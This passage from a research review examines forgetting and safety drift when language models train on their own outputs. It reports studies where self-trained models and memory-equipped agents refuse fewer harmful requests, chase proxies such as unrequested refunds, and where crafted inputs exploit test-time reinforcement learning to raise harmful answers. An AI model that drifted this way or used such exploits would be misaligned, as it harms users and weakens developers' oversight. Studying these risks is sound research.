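Zweiger and colleagues tested whether forgetting occurs in SEAL, a method in which a model writes notes on a passage (a "self-edit") and trains on them. The model received eight passages in turn and made one self-edit for each, keeping all its earlier updates. After each update, they questioned it on every passage it had seen so far, for a total of 36 measurements.

Accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually as edits accumulated, though it never collapsed completely. The measurements have standard errors of two to four percentage points, so a difference of less than about eight points between any two could easily be chance. The overall decline is therefore better evidence of forgetting than any single drop.

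SEAL was not trained to avoid forgetting. Its outer loop rewards a self-edit for correct answers about one passage, so an edit that taught the new passage and erased several old ones would still receive the full reward. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising such losses in the reward. They also attribute SEAL's lower accuracy when it learned 200 passages in one update to interference between gradients. In a combined update, the optimiser returns to every passage several times, which it never does when passages are learned one after another.

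Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, built on SEAL's code and ran a similar stream of eight passages 12 times, with a different random selection each time. They also added a check on each edit, which the last part of this section discusses. With a lenient version of the check, the final model scored on average 2.0 points below the untrained model on the first four passages and 10.2 points above it on the last four. Forgetting would be expected to produce this pattern, because fewer later edits could overwrite what the model learned from the most recent passages. With a stricter version, the model gained more on the first four passages (7.6 points) than on the last four (2.4 points). The stricter check may have protected old passages at the expense of new ones, but the score on each passage has a standard error of five points or more, so both patterns are uncertain.

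### Distance from the starting model

Developers could control forgetting more easily if they could predict it without testing every old skill. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes predicting it from the KL divergence between the starting model and the updated one, measured only on the new task's questions.

"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" reports training dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B on each of three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Some versions were fine-tuned on fixed answers from an outside source. The others were trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. Old skills were then tested on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. Versions trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all of their old skills as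 they improved on the new task. Fine-tuned versions that reached the same accuracy had lost much more, most of all in mathematics.

To find out why, they built a much smaller experiment. A network was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if the image was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. "2" was therefore a correct response to an 8, and the network could get every answer right in many different ways. It had also learned to recognise items of clothing, and they measured forgetting by how much of that skill it lost. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. This counts against the common explanation, which Charlie O'Neill gave in the discussion mentioned earlier, that reinforcement learning forgets less because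 it changes the weights less.

A correlation of this kind could have a hidden cause, so the paper's most persuasive evidence is an intervention. In the digit task, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal could calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the network's existing outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The forgetting therefore comes from labels that are far from what the model would have produced, not from fine-tuning itself.

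For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal attribute the rest to noisy measurements, which is plausible, but there could be other causes. They also say they don't know why a large shift on a new task harms performance on old ones, or whether the rule holds for the largest models.

### Is learning from one's own outputs gentler?

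Reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers A half of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and both B and C are acceptable. The nearest model that is always right drops A and keeps B and C in their old proportions, at 60% and 40%. In general, if the model is right with probability *p*, the distance to this nearest solution is

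−ln *p*,

which here is 0.69. Fine-tuning on outside answers that all happen to say C leads to a model that is equally accurate but at a distance of 1.61. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, under idealised conditions, the policy gradient converges to the nearest solution. (The proof measures KL divergence from the updated model to the original, whereas the opposite direction predicted forgetting slightly better. In the digit task the two were almost equally good, at 93% and 96%.)

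Reinforcement learning trains on answers sampled from the model and, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, also makes wrong answers less likely. An experiment on the chemistry task separated these two differences and found that the sampling explained the reduced forgetting. A version trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot as little as GRPO, while a version trained on both right and wrong answers from an outside source forgot about as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

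These experiments don't show that self-training is safe, because they rewarded correct answers. The same arithmetic applies when the reward comes from a vote among the model's own answers, which can be wrong. Suppose 40% of a model's rollouts on a problem agree on a wrong answer and 5% are right. Learning to always give the wrong answer moves the model by a KL divergence of only 0.92, compared with 3.00 for the right answer. A small KL divergence protects what the model could already do, but it doesn't make the new answer correct. In He and colleagues' experiments, the models that collapsed had moved only about twice as far as the healthy ones.

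Text that a model wrote can also be far from what it would normally write. In SEAL, the model writes notes with a passage in its context, then trains to produce them without the passage. A statement about an unfamiliar bridge, for example, is likely with the passage in context but very unlikely without it. The update therefore resembles fine-tuning on outside text, which may be one reason why SEAL forgets.

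Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested a way to avoid this. Their method, SDFT, is a form of the on-policy self-distillation that Patel favours. The student answers from the question alone, while the teacher is also given an expert's solution. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's.

The student writes the text under normal conditions, so the update starts from what it would actually write. On a set of tool-use requests, Qwen2.5-7B made the right call 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time as teacher, as expected, since the teacher had a solution to each request. The more informative result is that the teacher's outputs stayed close to the starting model's, which gives the student a nearby target. The KL divergence between them was only 0.68 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), compared with 1.26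 for a model fine-tuned on the same solutions.

In their main test of continual learning, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence. The model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones when trained with SDFT, but with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on each skill dropped soon after training moved to the next. A model trained with SDFT also learned new facts from about 200,000 tokens of encyclopedia articles on the natural disasters of 2025. It answered 89% of direct questions with every detail correct, and 98% of questions that needed the facts only indirectly. A model fine-tuned on questions and answers about the articles scored 80% on both.

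This is good evidence that a method can learn several things in a row with little forgetting, but it covers only three skills. The model's own judgement also played a small part, because the student's outputs were corrected using an expert's solution to every training question. The abstract claims no "performance regression", but the discussion acknowledges that some loss of earlier abilities remains. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (July 2026) is more cautious and says only that such methods "have claimed" near-seamless continual learning. It also mentions a related method, SDPO, whose teacher sees feedback from the environment, such as error messages, instead of a correct solution. That would suit a deployed agent better, since few users supply worked solutions.

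SDFT also depends on how well the model can use an example in its context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the model had three billion weights, but four points better with seven billion and seven points better with 14 billion. SDFT also caused a small, odd case of drift. The teacher often began its answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", and the student learned to do the same although it had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the training removed the habit, but Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues call this a heuristic fix, and it requires someone to notice the habit first.

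### Training on a failing routine

Drift can also build up within a single long task. An agent that can't find a key may open the same drawer again and again. If it trains on its own messages as it goes, each useless attempt makes the next one more likely. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the repeated self-training loop.

It might seem to contradict the finding that a model's own samples are gentle. In theory, a model that trained on a very large fresh sample of its own text, with every text counting equally, would not change at all on average, because

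E[∇ log π(*y*)] = 0

when the text *y* comes from the model π itself. An agent, however, trains on one message at a time. The update makes that particular message more probable, so the agent is more likely to write it again and train on it again.

In their July 2026 experiments, an agent played ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores with a limit of 50 steps. Every five steps, an optimiser updated a small adapter on one of three texts: the agent's latest message, the game's latest response, or a summary of progress so far. Before each update, the software compared the new text with everything the adapter had already trained on. In agentic test-time training (aTTT), it gives each token a weight of

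*w* = max(0.05, 1/(1 + *f*)),

where *f* is the number of earlier appearances of the most repeated three-token sequence that contains the token. If the agent has already trained three times on the words "open the drawer", each of those words now counts a quarter as much as a new one. If the drawer turns out to contain a mug this time, "mug" keeps its full weight.

Qwen3.5-9B completed the following shares of the 140 tasks, averaged over three runs, when it trained on its own messages:

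| Method | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.7 |
| One round of training before the task | 52.4 |
| Training during the task, all tokens equal | 53.1 |
| The same, but skipping highly repetitive updates | 53.8 |
| aTTT | 55.7 |

On SWE-bench Lite, where agents fix bugs in real software, aTTT with progress summaries raised the same model's success rate from 35.6% to 38.4%. It raised a 27-billion-parameter model's rate from 57.8% to 62.7%.

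The evidence that the loop causes drift is stronger than the evidence that it causes failure. In failed ALFWorld tasks, training with all tokens weighted equally raised the adapter's KL divergence from the starting model above 2.0, while aTTT kept it below 0.5. But equal weighting completed slightly more tasks than no training. Training can make an agent more repetitive, but agents also get stuck without it. In the tasks that only aTTT completed, more than 80% of the untrained agent's text eventually repeated what it had written before.

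The reweighting itself seems to help. It beat equal weighting in all nine combinations of model and training text, although several of the differences were within the margin of error. For Qwen3.5-9B, two simpler remedies did worse than doing nothing. Placing the progress summaries in the context gave 49.3%, and a standard penalty on repeated words gave 49.7%.

However, the weights depend on an action's wording, not on whether the action makes sense. An agent that restates a bad plan in new words trains on it at nearly full strength, while one that correctly repeats a useful step learns less from it. Wang, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their method controls repetition without judging relevance. They think the method mostly preserves abilities the model already has. This fits the results for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, which completed only 1.9% of the ALFWorld tasks without training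 and at most 5.5% with it.

### What each remedy costs

Discarding each update after its task rules out lasting forgetting and needs no data from earlier tasks. aTTT deletes its adapter at the end of every episode, and TT-SI restores the original weights after every request. But nothing learned on one task carries over to the next, so aTTT's five-point gain in ALFWorld stays the same however many tasks it completes. Kaya and colleagues' adapters for single image questions likewise gained much less than one adapter for a whole benchmark. A reset also doesn't prevent forgetting or drift during a task. Even with separate processors for the updates, aTTT takes 1.9 times as long as running the agent without it.

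To limit forgetting, a model can rehearse old examples alongside new ones. This requires keeping the old examples, which is a problem if they came from users who want them deleted. Rehearsing all of them also soon takes a lot of computation. A system that learned 1,000 passages one at a time and rehearsed all the earlier ones at each step would process 500,500 passages in total. Some variants use less computation by training the model to reproduce its earlier behaviour instead of rehearsing old data. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested one in which the model is fine-tuned on a new task, then trained on general questions to match the starting model's answers. This restored some but not all of the lost abilities, and it added a second stage of training.

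Developers can keep a model close to its starting point by penalising KL divergence from the starting model during training, or by choosing a method that keeps the divergence low, such as SDFT. Limiting KL divergence requires only the outputs of both models, not an answer key or old data. SDFT takes about 2.5 times the computation of fine-tuning and four times as long, because the model being trained has to generate its answers first. Staying close to the starting model also restricts what a model can learn. SDFT worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step, because that requires a large change in how it writes.

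If the limit on each update is measured from the previous model rather than the original, many small changes can add up. In one test, Hoy and Celik allowed each edit a KL divergence of 0.5 bits per token, and after eight edits the final model was 1.46 bits per token from the starting one.

**STABLE rejects edits that do too much damage to old skills.** Before merging an edit into the model, the software asks the edited model questions about the passages it learned earlier. If the damage exceeds a set budget, the software looks for a factor between 0.1 and 1 that scales the edit down enough to stay within the budget, and rejects the edit if it finds none. Hoy and Celik tried two budgets for each of three measures of damage: the fall in correct answers, the fall in the model's confidence in its own answers (in bits per token), and KL divergence. The software checked 84 edits in each test, skipping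 the first edit in each run because there were no earlier passages to damage.

| Measure and budget | Edits scaled down or rejected | Final KL divergence from the start (bits per token) | Average change in accuracy over the eight passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 10% | 33 | 1.46 | +4.1 |
| Correct answers, 7% | 41 | 1.39 | +5.0 |
| Confidence, 0.08 | 50 | 1.35 | +2.7 |
| Confidence, 0.06 | 61 | 1.84 | +1.8 |
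| KL divergence, 0.7 | 24 | 1.56 | +1.9 |
| KL divergence, 0.5 | 42 | 1.46 | −2.5 |

Hoy and Celik describe their best result as a cumulative improvement of 40%, which is the sum of the gains on eight passages. The average gain is therefore 5.0 points. A single SEAL edit raised accuracy by 14.3 points over the untrained model, or by 7.0 points without SEAL's outer loop, so by the end the model lacked a good part of what it could have learned from the edits. It had probably forgotten some of this, and it never learned some of it because the software had shrunk the edits.

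They conclude that the check reduces forgetting, but they compare it only with the untrained model. The benefit of checking remains unknown because there was no run in which the software merged every edit in full. The ranking of the three measures is also uncertain, because each average in the last column has a standard error of roughly three to four points. A direct test of old answers would plausibly work best, since it measures forgetting itself. The stricter KL budget did worst, and rejected edits alone can't explain its loss, because a model that rejected every edit would have shown no change.

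Testing old answers is also the most demanding option. Someone has to keep questions and correct answers for everything the model has learned, and the list grows with every edit. Each edit that fails the first test needs up to five more evaluations to find an acceptable size. The test also can't detect damage to anything the list doesn't cover. An edit could preserve the model's answers about all the earlier passages and still make it worse at arithmetic or less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

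## Changes in safety behaviour and values during self-training

A model can keep its skills through many updates and still start doing things it used to refuse. Researchers often call this value drift, but the term covers three different changes, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

### Three meanings of value drift

| Change | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses fewer harmful requests | A coding agent that declined to write malware now writes it | More harmful answers to the same requests after training, beyond what greater competence would explain |
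| The model pursues a proxy for the task | A customer-service agent gives refunds that nobody asked for, because refunds used to earn high ratings | The agent takes the high-scoring action even where it plainly hurts the user or the company |
| The model has different aims | An agent steers unrelated jobs towards gaining more computing power | The same goal appears across unrelated tasks, survives changes of prompt and guides the model even when it costs reward |

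A refusal is an exception to a model's general habit of doing what users ask. If training weakens refusals, the model becomes more dangerous, but the general habit may not change. Similarly, the refund agent may still be trying to satisfy customers but have bad evidence about what satisfies them. Refusals also do not prove that a model's aims are good, since a model with harmful aims could still refuse to write malware.

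Most experiments so far measure the first change, and a few measure the second. Evidence for the third is much thinner.

### Fewer refusals after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the word "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. To study changes in the weights, they tested models that other teams had already trained. Four of these were trained with Absolute-Zero, in which one model invents and solves programming problems and is rewarded for solutions that Python confirms. The table compares each model before and after self-training. It gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered safely, except in the last column, which gives the percentage it refused.

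| Qwen2.5 model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen (refused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell. Some of the drops could individually be noise, such as the 4.5 points on HarmBench's 400 requests, but SALAD-Bench has about 21,000 requests and its scores fell by roughly six to nine points. The steepest drop was on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B coding model refused 50 of 160 requests for malicious code before self-training and one afterwards. This test is also the closest to the training, which rewarded writing working code and never rewarded refusing to write it.

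These models weren't very safe to begin with, and the two base models lacked the safety training that chat assistants receive. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar experiment on instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at first and about 70% to 75% after 500 steps. Refusal rates fell with both Absolute-Zero and EVOL-RL, a method that rewards majority answers. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. The paper predicts that longer training would erode safety further, although it also describes the refusal rates as having levelled off.

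A self-trained agent can appear less safe because it has become more capable. Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks of increasing difficulty. After self-training, it completed 55.3% of a set of unsafe tasks, up from 39.5%. But its success on ordinary tasks in a word processor had risen from 4.4% to 31.8%, so it might have completed more unsafe tasks without becoming more willing to attempt them. However, a judge model found unsafe intentions more often in most categories of risk, and the trained agent carried out harmful instructions that the original had explicitly refused, which suggests that its willingness changed too.

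Harmful training data doesn't seem to have caused the decline in safety. Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions from an Absolute-Zero run and found ordinary programming tasks. They then fine-tuned the original 7B coding model on all the correct solutions from the run. Its safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the original reinforcement learning. They suspect that the main cause is the pressure to optimise for a task. Many of the solutions came from later versions of the model, so the result also fits Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's finding that training on text far from a model's own outputs causes more forgetting.

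Further training can repair some of the damage. Shao and colleagues trained the 7B base model on 1,000 pairs of answers from a safety dataset, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%. The score was then only five requests out of 400 below the original 64.0%, though the paper calls the improvement insufficient. A more serious drawback is that the repair needs outside data and someone to decide when to apply it.

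### Memory as a separate route

An agent's behaviour can change in similar ways while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, work on software bugs for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. With these strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%.

They also tested whether memory leads agents to pursue a proxy. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the ratings that followed. A medical agent's record might show that patients liked reassurance and disliked being sent to hospital. None of seven leading models chose a harmful action without the records, but with them the models did so in 71.8% of cases on average. In one run, GPT-5 chose a harmful action in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5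 Pro in 39.

People wrote these records to make the shortcut tempting, so the figures measure how susceptible the models are, not how often the problem would arise in practice. However, a simulated customer-service agent developed the problem without such records. Its safety was stable for 50 rounds of conversation, until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

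The differences between subjects are evidence against a general change of aims. In the same run, Claude Sonnet 4 made the harmful choice in all ten customer-service cases and in none of the ten financial ones. When a user reported a gunshot wound, it recommended emergency care and said that safety must override satisfaction scores. An agent that had come to value ratings above everything else should have followed the record in that case too.

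The simplest remedy is an instruction that the memories are for reference only and that the agent must decide independently.

| Measure | Without memory (%) | With memory (%) | With memory and the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for malicious code refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Successful attacks on the coding agent | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Harmful choices in the 40 cases | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |

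The instruction undid 28% to 38% of the change, and the agent fixed 60% of 50 software bugs with or without it. Deleting the notes would undo all of the change, because the weights are still the original ones, but the agent fixed only 46% of those bugs before it had any notes. If the weights have changed, the developer has to restore an earlier version or retrain the model.

Later benchmarks mostly show that memory adds risk, though the size of the effect depends on how researchers count. *SEABench* (2026) reports that agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests after evolving, while the same agents failed none before. Over all 3,435 attempts, agents failed 1,105 (32%) with evolution and 833 (24%) without. The zero reflects which tests the researchers counted, so the eight-point difference is the better estimate of the average effect. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), agents that saved their own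 skills became more useful in 15 of 21 settings and did more harm on malicious tasks in 17. A saved record of a successful job can contain both a useful procedure and an unsafe step, so the agent reuses them together.

### What a majority vote does to refusals

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether TTRL, which rewards a model for giving its most common answer, changes how the model handles harmful requests. They trained five small instruction-tuned models on AMC mathematics problems. In some runs they mixed in other requests, some harmful and some ordinary. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to the same set of harmful test requests before and after training.

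| Model | Mathematics only | Harmful requests mixed in | Ordinary instructions mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 27 → 24 | 27 → 5 | 27 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 22 → 21 | 22 → 10 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 9 → 7 | 9 → 2 | 9 → 22 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 5 → 4 | 5 → 1 | 4 → 20 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 |

Training on mathematics alone made little difference. Training on harmful requests made most of the models safer, while training on ordinary instructions made all of them less safe. Khattar and colleagues attribute this to amplification, in which a model's usual response to a request wins the vote and training reinforces it. On their account, models that usually refuse harmful requests learn to refuse more, while practice at following ordinary instructions makes models more compliant in general.

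The first half of this explanation fits the data better than the second. Khattar and colleagues tested each model on three sets of harmful requests. Harmful answers became less common in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and request set, stayed level in one, and rose from 82% to 94% in the other. Two more combinations also began with mostly harmful answers, but the share fell from 90% to 88% in one and from 74% to zero in the other. If self-training always strengthened the dominant tendency, the share would have risen in both.

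The way TTRL counts votes may explain the exceptions. Its software was written for mathematics and uses the last token as the label when an answer isn't a number. Refusals tend to end in the same few phrases, while harmful answers end in many different ways. Suppose 47 of 64 rollouts comply, each with a different last token, and 17 refuse with the same last token. Refusal then has the most common label, so TTRL reinforces it even though only 27% of the rollouts refused. A system that grouped answers by meaning might reinforce the harmful ones instead.

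Safer behaviour also came with lower accuracy in mathematics. TTRL on mathematics alone raised the 3B Llama model's AMC accuracy from 22.0% to 31.5%, but with harmful requests mixed in, accuracy ended between 18.1% and 21.7%, depending on the set of requests. All 15 combinations did worse than training on mathematics alone, and eight ended below the model's starting accuracy.

Some of these models seem to have collapsed. One Llama model began telling users that a problem was a classic and that the answer was 0, even when it wasn't. A low rate of harmful answers means little for such a model, because a stock phrase isn't harmful whatever the request. Collapse can't explain every case, though, because the 0.5B Qwen model that went from 74% harmful answers to zero also became better at mathematics than it had been before training.

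An attacker who knows how the method works can do much more damage. With inputs designed to exploit the reward, the 8B Llama model's share of harmful answers on the fixed test set rose from about 1% to 45%, and its mathematics accuracy fell to 3.3%. Khattar and colleagues also tried a simple filter that withholds the reward when the winning answer isn't a number. The filter stopped ordinary harmful requests from affecting the smallest Qwen model's refusals or mathematics, but the designed inputs got past it.

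### Safe answers that produce an unsafe model

This kind of amplification doesn't require a vote. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied a method close to the on-policy self-distillation that Patel favours for learning on the job. In their version, the teacher's context contains only a short piece of extra text, and the updated student becomes the next teacher.

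The experiment used 20 harmful requests, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely. The extra text was harmless, such as the word "Excellent" or a remark about liking owls. When the extra text was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the training answers, Phi-4's compliance rate on a separate test of 440 harmful requests rose from 26% to 94%, and Qwen3-14B's rose from 31% to 97%. When the student wrote the answers, compliance rose only to between 47% and 57%. A control text that told the model not to help did not increase compliance.

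They propose that the extra text slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, and that repetition magnifies the change. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer with a probability of 0.1%, and each round multiplies the odds by 1.1. The probability is still below 1% after 20 rounds, passes 50% after 73 and reaches 93% after 100. Someone who read the answers from the early rounds would see almost only refusals. In support of this explanation, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the difference from the original model was concentrated in the first tokens of the answers, where earlier research had located much of the effect of safety training.

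Similar changes occurred when a second model played a user who praised the refusals, with compliance rising to as much as 64%. The effect was stronger in larger models. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, became slightly less compliant, while the largest, with 32 billion, gained 64 percentage points. Part of this trend arises because the smaller models complied more often to begin with and had less room to rise.

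The figures describe something close to the worst point in each run. Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded versions of the model that produced too much nonsense, then chose the one that scored highest for harmful behaviour on a separate set of requests. A developer who stopped at another point might see less damage. Randomly chosen harmless prompts caused no misalignment. The researchers found harmless prompts that did, but only by using an already misaligned model to search for them, so the result doesn't show that ordinary traffic would often contain such prompts. The study also leaves open whether refusals would erode if the same method trained a model on useful work such as programming.

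### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one model's preference passes to another through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats a version of the experiment in which a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A program removes everything except the numbers. A student model trained on 10,000 of these examples becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, although it has never seen the instruction.

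A shared starting point helps to explain how this could happen. Suppose the teacher began as a copy of the student and then changed its weights by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output for some unrelated text. The teacher's outputs on that text differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

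*d* · η*J*ᵀ*Jd* = η|*Jd*|²,

which can't be negative. To a first approximation, imitating the teacher on any text therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. The argument doesn't determine which traits come along, and it fails if the two models began with different weights.

Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. It was strongest at intermediate ranks of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. After training on data from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) used in training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

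This is only partly reassuring for models that train themselves, because many of them use LoRA adapters and keep the same system prompt throughout. Cursor's Composer, which updates all its weights, seems less exposed. Earlier experiments had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation holds for those models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

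When a model trains on its own text under unchanged conditions, teacher and student are identical, so *d* is zero and there is no hidden difference to pass on. The risk arises when the two differ, for example when a model writes its training examples while following one customer's instructions, or with a store of memories in its context, and then learns from those examples without the instructions or memories. Removing every mention of these from the examples might not remove their influence. Subliminal learning also needs a teacher that already has the trait, whereas the models in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments became unsafe without starting from an unsafe teacher.

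### Narrow training that spreads

Emergent misalignment is a second way in which training data could change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the data. In the 2025 experiment that gave the effect its name, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a narrow set of insecure computer code, and the model then misbehaved on prompts unrelated to programming. This is closer to the third meaning of value drift than a loss of refusals is, because the change appears across unrelated situations. It does not show that the model has a new aim, since broad misbehaviour need not serve any single goal.

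People chose the insecure code in that experiment, so it doesn't apply directly to self-training, but a model can also produce insecure code without being asked. Shao and colleagues gave 25 tasks to agents built on eight leading models, choosing each task because it is prone to a particular security flaw. Depending on the model, the tool the agent wrote was vulnerable in 24% to 48% of cases. A coding agent that trains on its successful programs could therefore train on insecure ones if its tests check only whether a program works.

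It is unknown whether training a model on its own programs, some of them insecure, would change its behaviour elsewhere. Training on an unselected sample of those programs wouldn't change its behaviour on average, so the reward would have to favour insecure programs over secure ones, perhaps because they are shorter or finish sooner. Betley and colleagues' result is a reason to look for such a bias, but it isn't evidence that self-training produces one.

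### How much is peculiar to self-training?

Ordinary fine-tuning also makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues showed before these studies that harmless instruction data can be enough to cause this, and *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same effect from harmless reasoning training. After that training, some models reason their way around their safety training when given a harmful request. A fair test of self-training would therefore compare it with ordinary training that improves skill by the same amount. Shao and colleagues' fine-tuning comparison comes closest. Reinforcement learning did less damage than fine-tuning in that comparison, but both versions learned from the model's own solutions.

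Safety erosion isn't inevitable. *Self-Jailbreaking* reports that a small amount of safety data during reasoning training can keep a model safe. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), safety training raised Phi-4's safety score from 1.78 to 2.81, and the score was still 2.78 after subsequent helpfulness training. But safety training also lowered the model's helpfulness score from 2.67 to 1.53, and helpfulness training raised it only to 1.77. Safety may have survived partly because the helpfulness training changed the model so little.

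## Whether a long chain of self-made updates can stay stable

Small losses add up over a long series of updates. If a model loses 0.5% of its remaining correct answers with each update, it keeps about 61% of its original correct answers after 100 updates and about 8% after 500. A system that updates itself for months can therefore decline even if each update looks harmless. Whether the system counts as stable also depends on what is supposed to stay the same.

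### Three senses of stability

A model's performance is stable if, after every update, its accuracy on its intended tasks is at least as high as it was before the first one. Its behaviour is stable if it stays within set bounds after every update, such as giving harmful answers to at most 2% of harmful requests. Its aims are stable if it keeps pursuing the same things across different tasks. Aims have no similar numerical test, because researchers have to infer them from what a model does in many situations.

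Imagine a pharmacy's assistant that answers questions about doses and must pass every question about a child to a pharmacist. It can keep any one kind of stability and lose the others:

| What stays stable | The assistant after 200 updates |
|---|---|
| Performance only | It gets as many doses right as before, but it answers questions about children itself and steers customers towards expensive products |
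| Behaviour only | It passes on every question about a child, but it has forgotten many drugs and now mainly tries to end conversations quickly |
| Aims only | It still tries to get each customer the right dose, but it has forgotten many drugs and answers questions about children to save parents time |

Stability is also not useful on its own. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in 99.9% of its rollouts. In a vote of 64, all the rollouts agree 94% of the time, and TTRL then doesn't change the weights, so the model stays stable but is almost always wrong. A frozen model is stable in all three senses too, so the hard part is staying stable while still learning.

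### The case that errors persist or grow

The pessimistic argument rests on four premises:

- The training signal comes from the model.
- The signal tends to be wrong where the model is wrong.
- Each update strengthens both the wrong answer and the judgement that approved it.
- Nothing outside the loop corrects either of them.

If all four hold, the model's errors persist, and they grow if updates also spread them to other problems.

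The training signal often comes only partly from the model itself. *Continuous Self-Improvement of Large Language Models by Test-time Training* describes VDS-TTT, in which a separately learned verifier scores several of the model's answers to each question. The model trains on the best answer if its score passes a threshold. The verifier adds information from outside the model, and the paper reports relative gains of up to 32% over the original model. But a learned verifier makes errors too, and a model that trains on its scores for long enough may learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier rates highly.

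The damage from shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose a model grades its own attempts and trains only on those it approves. Let *a* be the chance that it approves a right attempt and *b* the chance that it approves a wrong one. Then

odds that an approved attempt is right = (*a*/*b*) × odds that any attempt is right.

If 80% of the model's attempts are right, the odds that an attempt is right are 4 to 1 before grading. If the model then approves 80% of its right attempts (*a*) and 20% of its wrong ones (*b*), the odds among approved attempts rise to 16 to 1, so 94% of them are right. But if it approves 90% of its wrong attempts, only 78% of the approved attempts are right, which is lower than the 80% without grading.

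*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on systems that improve themselves repeatedly. It cites Chen and colleagues, who found that when one model writes tasks and another solves them, the two can increasingly agree on wrong answers. It also cites Song and colleagues, who found that a model's reviews of code became more favourable while the code got worse.

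An update doesn't always strengthen both errors. In He and colleagues' experiments, practice on one problem sometimes corrected errors on another. If the labels come from the original model and never change, as in one of Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, the errors in the training signal can persist but can't grow. If the grader changes along with the model, those errors can get worse. Pu and colleagues report that graders can become more lenient without any gain in the ability they are supposed to measure.

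Whether errors take over in the long run depends most on outside correction. Let *e* be the share of problems that a model gets wrong. In each round, suppose side effects of training turn a fraction *s* of its right answers wrong, and an outside check corrects a fraction *c* of its wrong ones:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ + *s*(1 − *e*ₜ) − *c* *e*ₜ.

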